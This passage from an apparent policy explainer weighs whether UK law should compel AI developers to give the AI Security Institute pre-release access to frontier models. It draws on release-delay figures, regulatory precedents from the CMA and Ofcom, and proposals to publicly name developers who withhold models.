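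Researchers also disagree about what Britain should do. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, supports leaving most uses of AI to existing regulators but says that frontier models may need a more centralised approach. Cavanaugh and Camilleri focus on making AISI less dependent on access to unreleased models, for example by helping British companies that test AI and by researching how to verify developers' claims.

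Some evidence supports Reynolds's warning about losing access. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The UK has no compulsory testing, so the 7% must have other causes, such as data protection law or commercial choices.

The EU figure is a better guide to what a stricter law might do. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Most models still reach the EU without a delay, and the gap between the two figures is only four percentage points. But the EU is a much larger market than Britain, so developers have more reason to accept its rules. Even a short delay could matter for a model that British security teams need urgently.

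### Would compulsion end voluntary co-operation?

At present, a developer that wants AISI's help may lend it engineers, share a version of its model without safeguards, and mention a worrying result before anyone asks. If the law listed what the developer had to provide, its lawyers might advise it to provide nothing more. They might also worry that AISI would pass anything extra to a regulator that could fine the company. Parliament could reduce that worry by keeping AISI separate from the regulator, but the regulator would then need another way to learn when a developer gives AISI poor access.

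The record suggests that a regulator can have legal powers and still get companies to co-operate. Meta changed the terms of its Muse agent after several weeks of talks with the CMA, which could have fined it later. It has also promised Ofcom new measures against grooming, even though it is suing Ofcom over fines and data. The CMA says that 90% of the businesses it wrote to about reviews improved their policies. These companies co-operated partly because they knew the regulator could use its legal powers if they did not.

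But none of them had to hand over anything as valuable as an unreleased model. A company can easily change a contract or a reviews policy, and the regulator can read the result. The extra help AISI receives is hard to specify in law, so a regulator might not notice if it stopped.

Regulators are already trying an approach between the two. In their November letter about personal AI agents, the CMA, Ofcom and two other regulators told companies to come to them before launching, and stressed that existing law applies (KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*). A company that ignores them can still launch, but it risks an investigation afterwards. This approach would work less well for AI models if their main dangers could not be corrected after release.

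MPs have also suggested publicly naming developers as a penalty. According to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*, the Commons science committee urged the next government in 2024 to name developers that did not submit their models, after reports that AISI could not get some models before release. Some companies fear being named, as Euro Car Parks went to court to keep its name out of an announcement. Naming would also be fast, because AISI could publish a developer's name on the day of the release.

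But the press reported within days that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, and the company could cite its talks with the US government as an explanation. Publicity would probably work better on a developer that had no such explanation. A law could make publicity more effective by requiring every developer to state publicly, at release, whether AISI had tested the model and received all the access it asked for.
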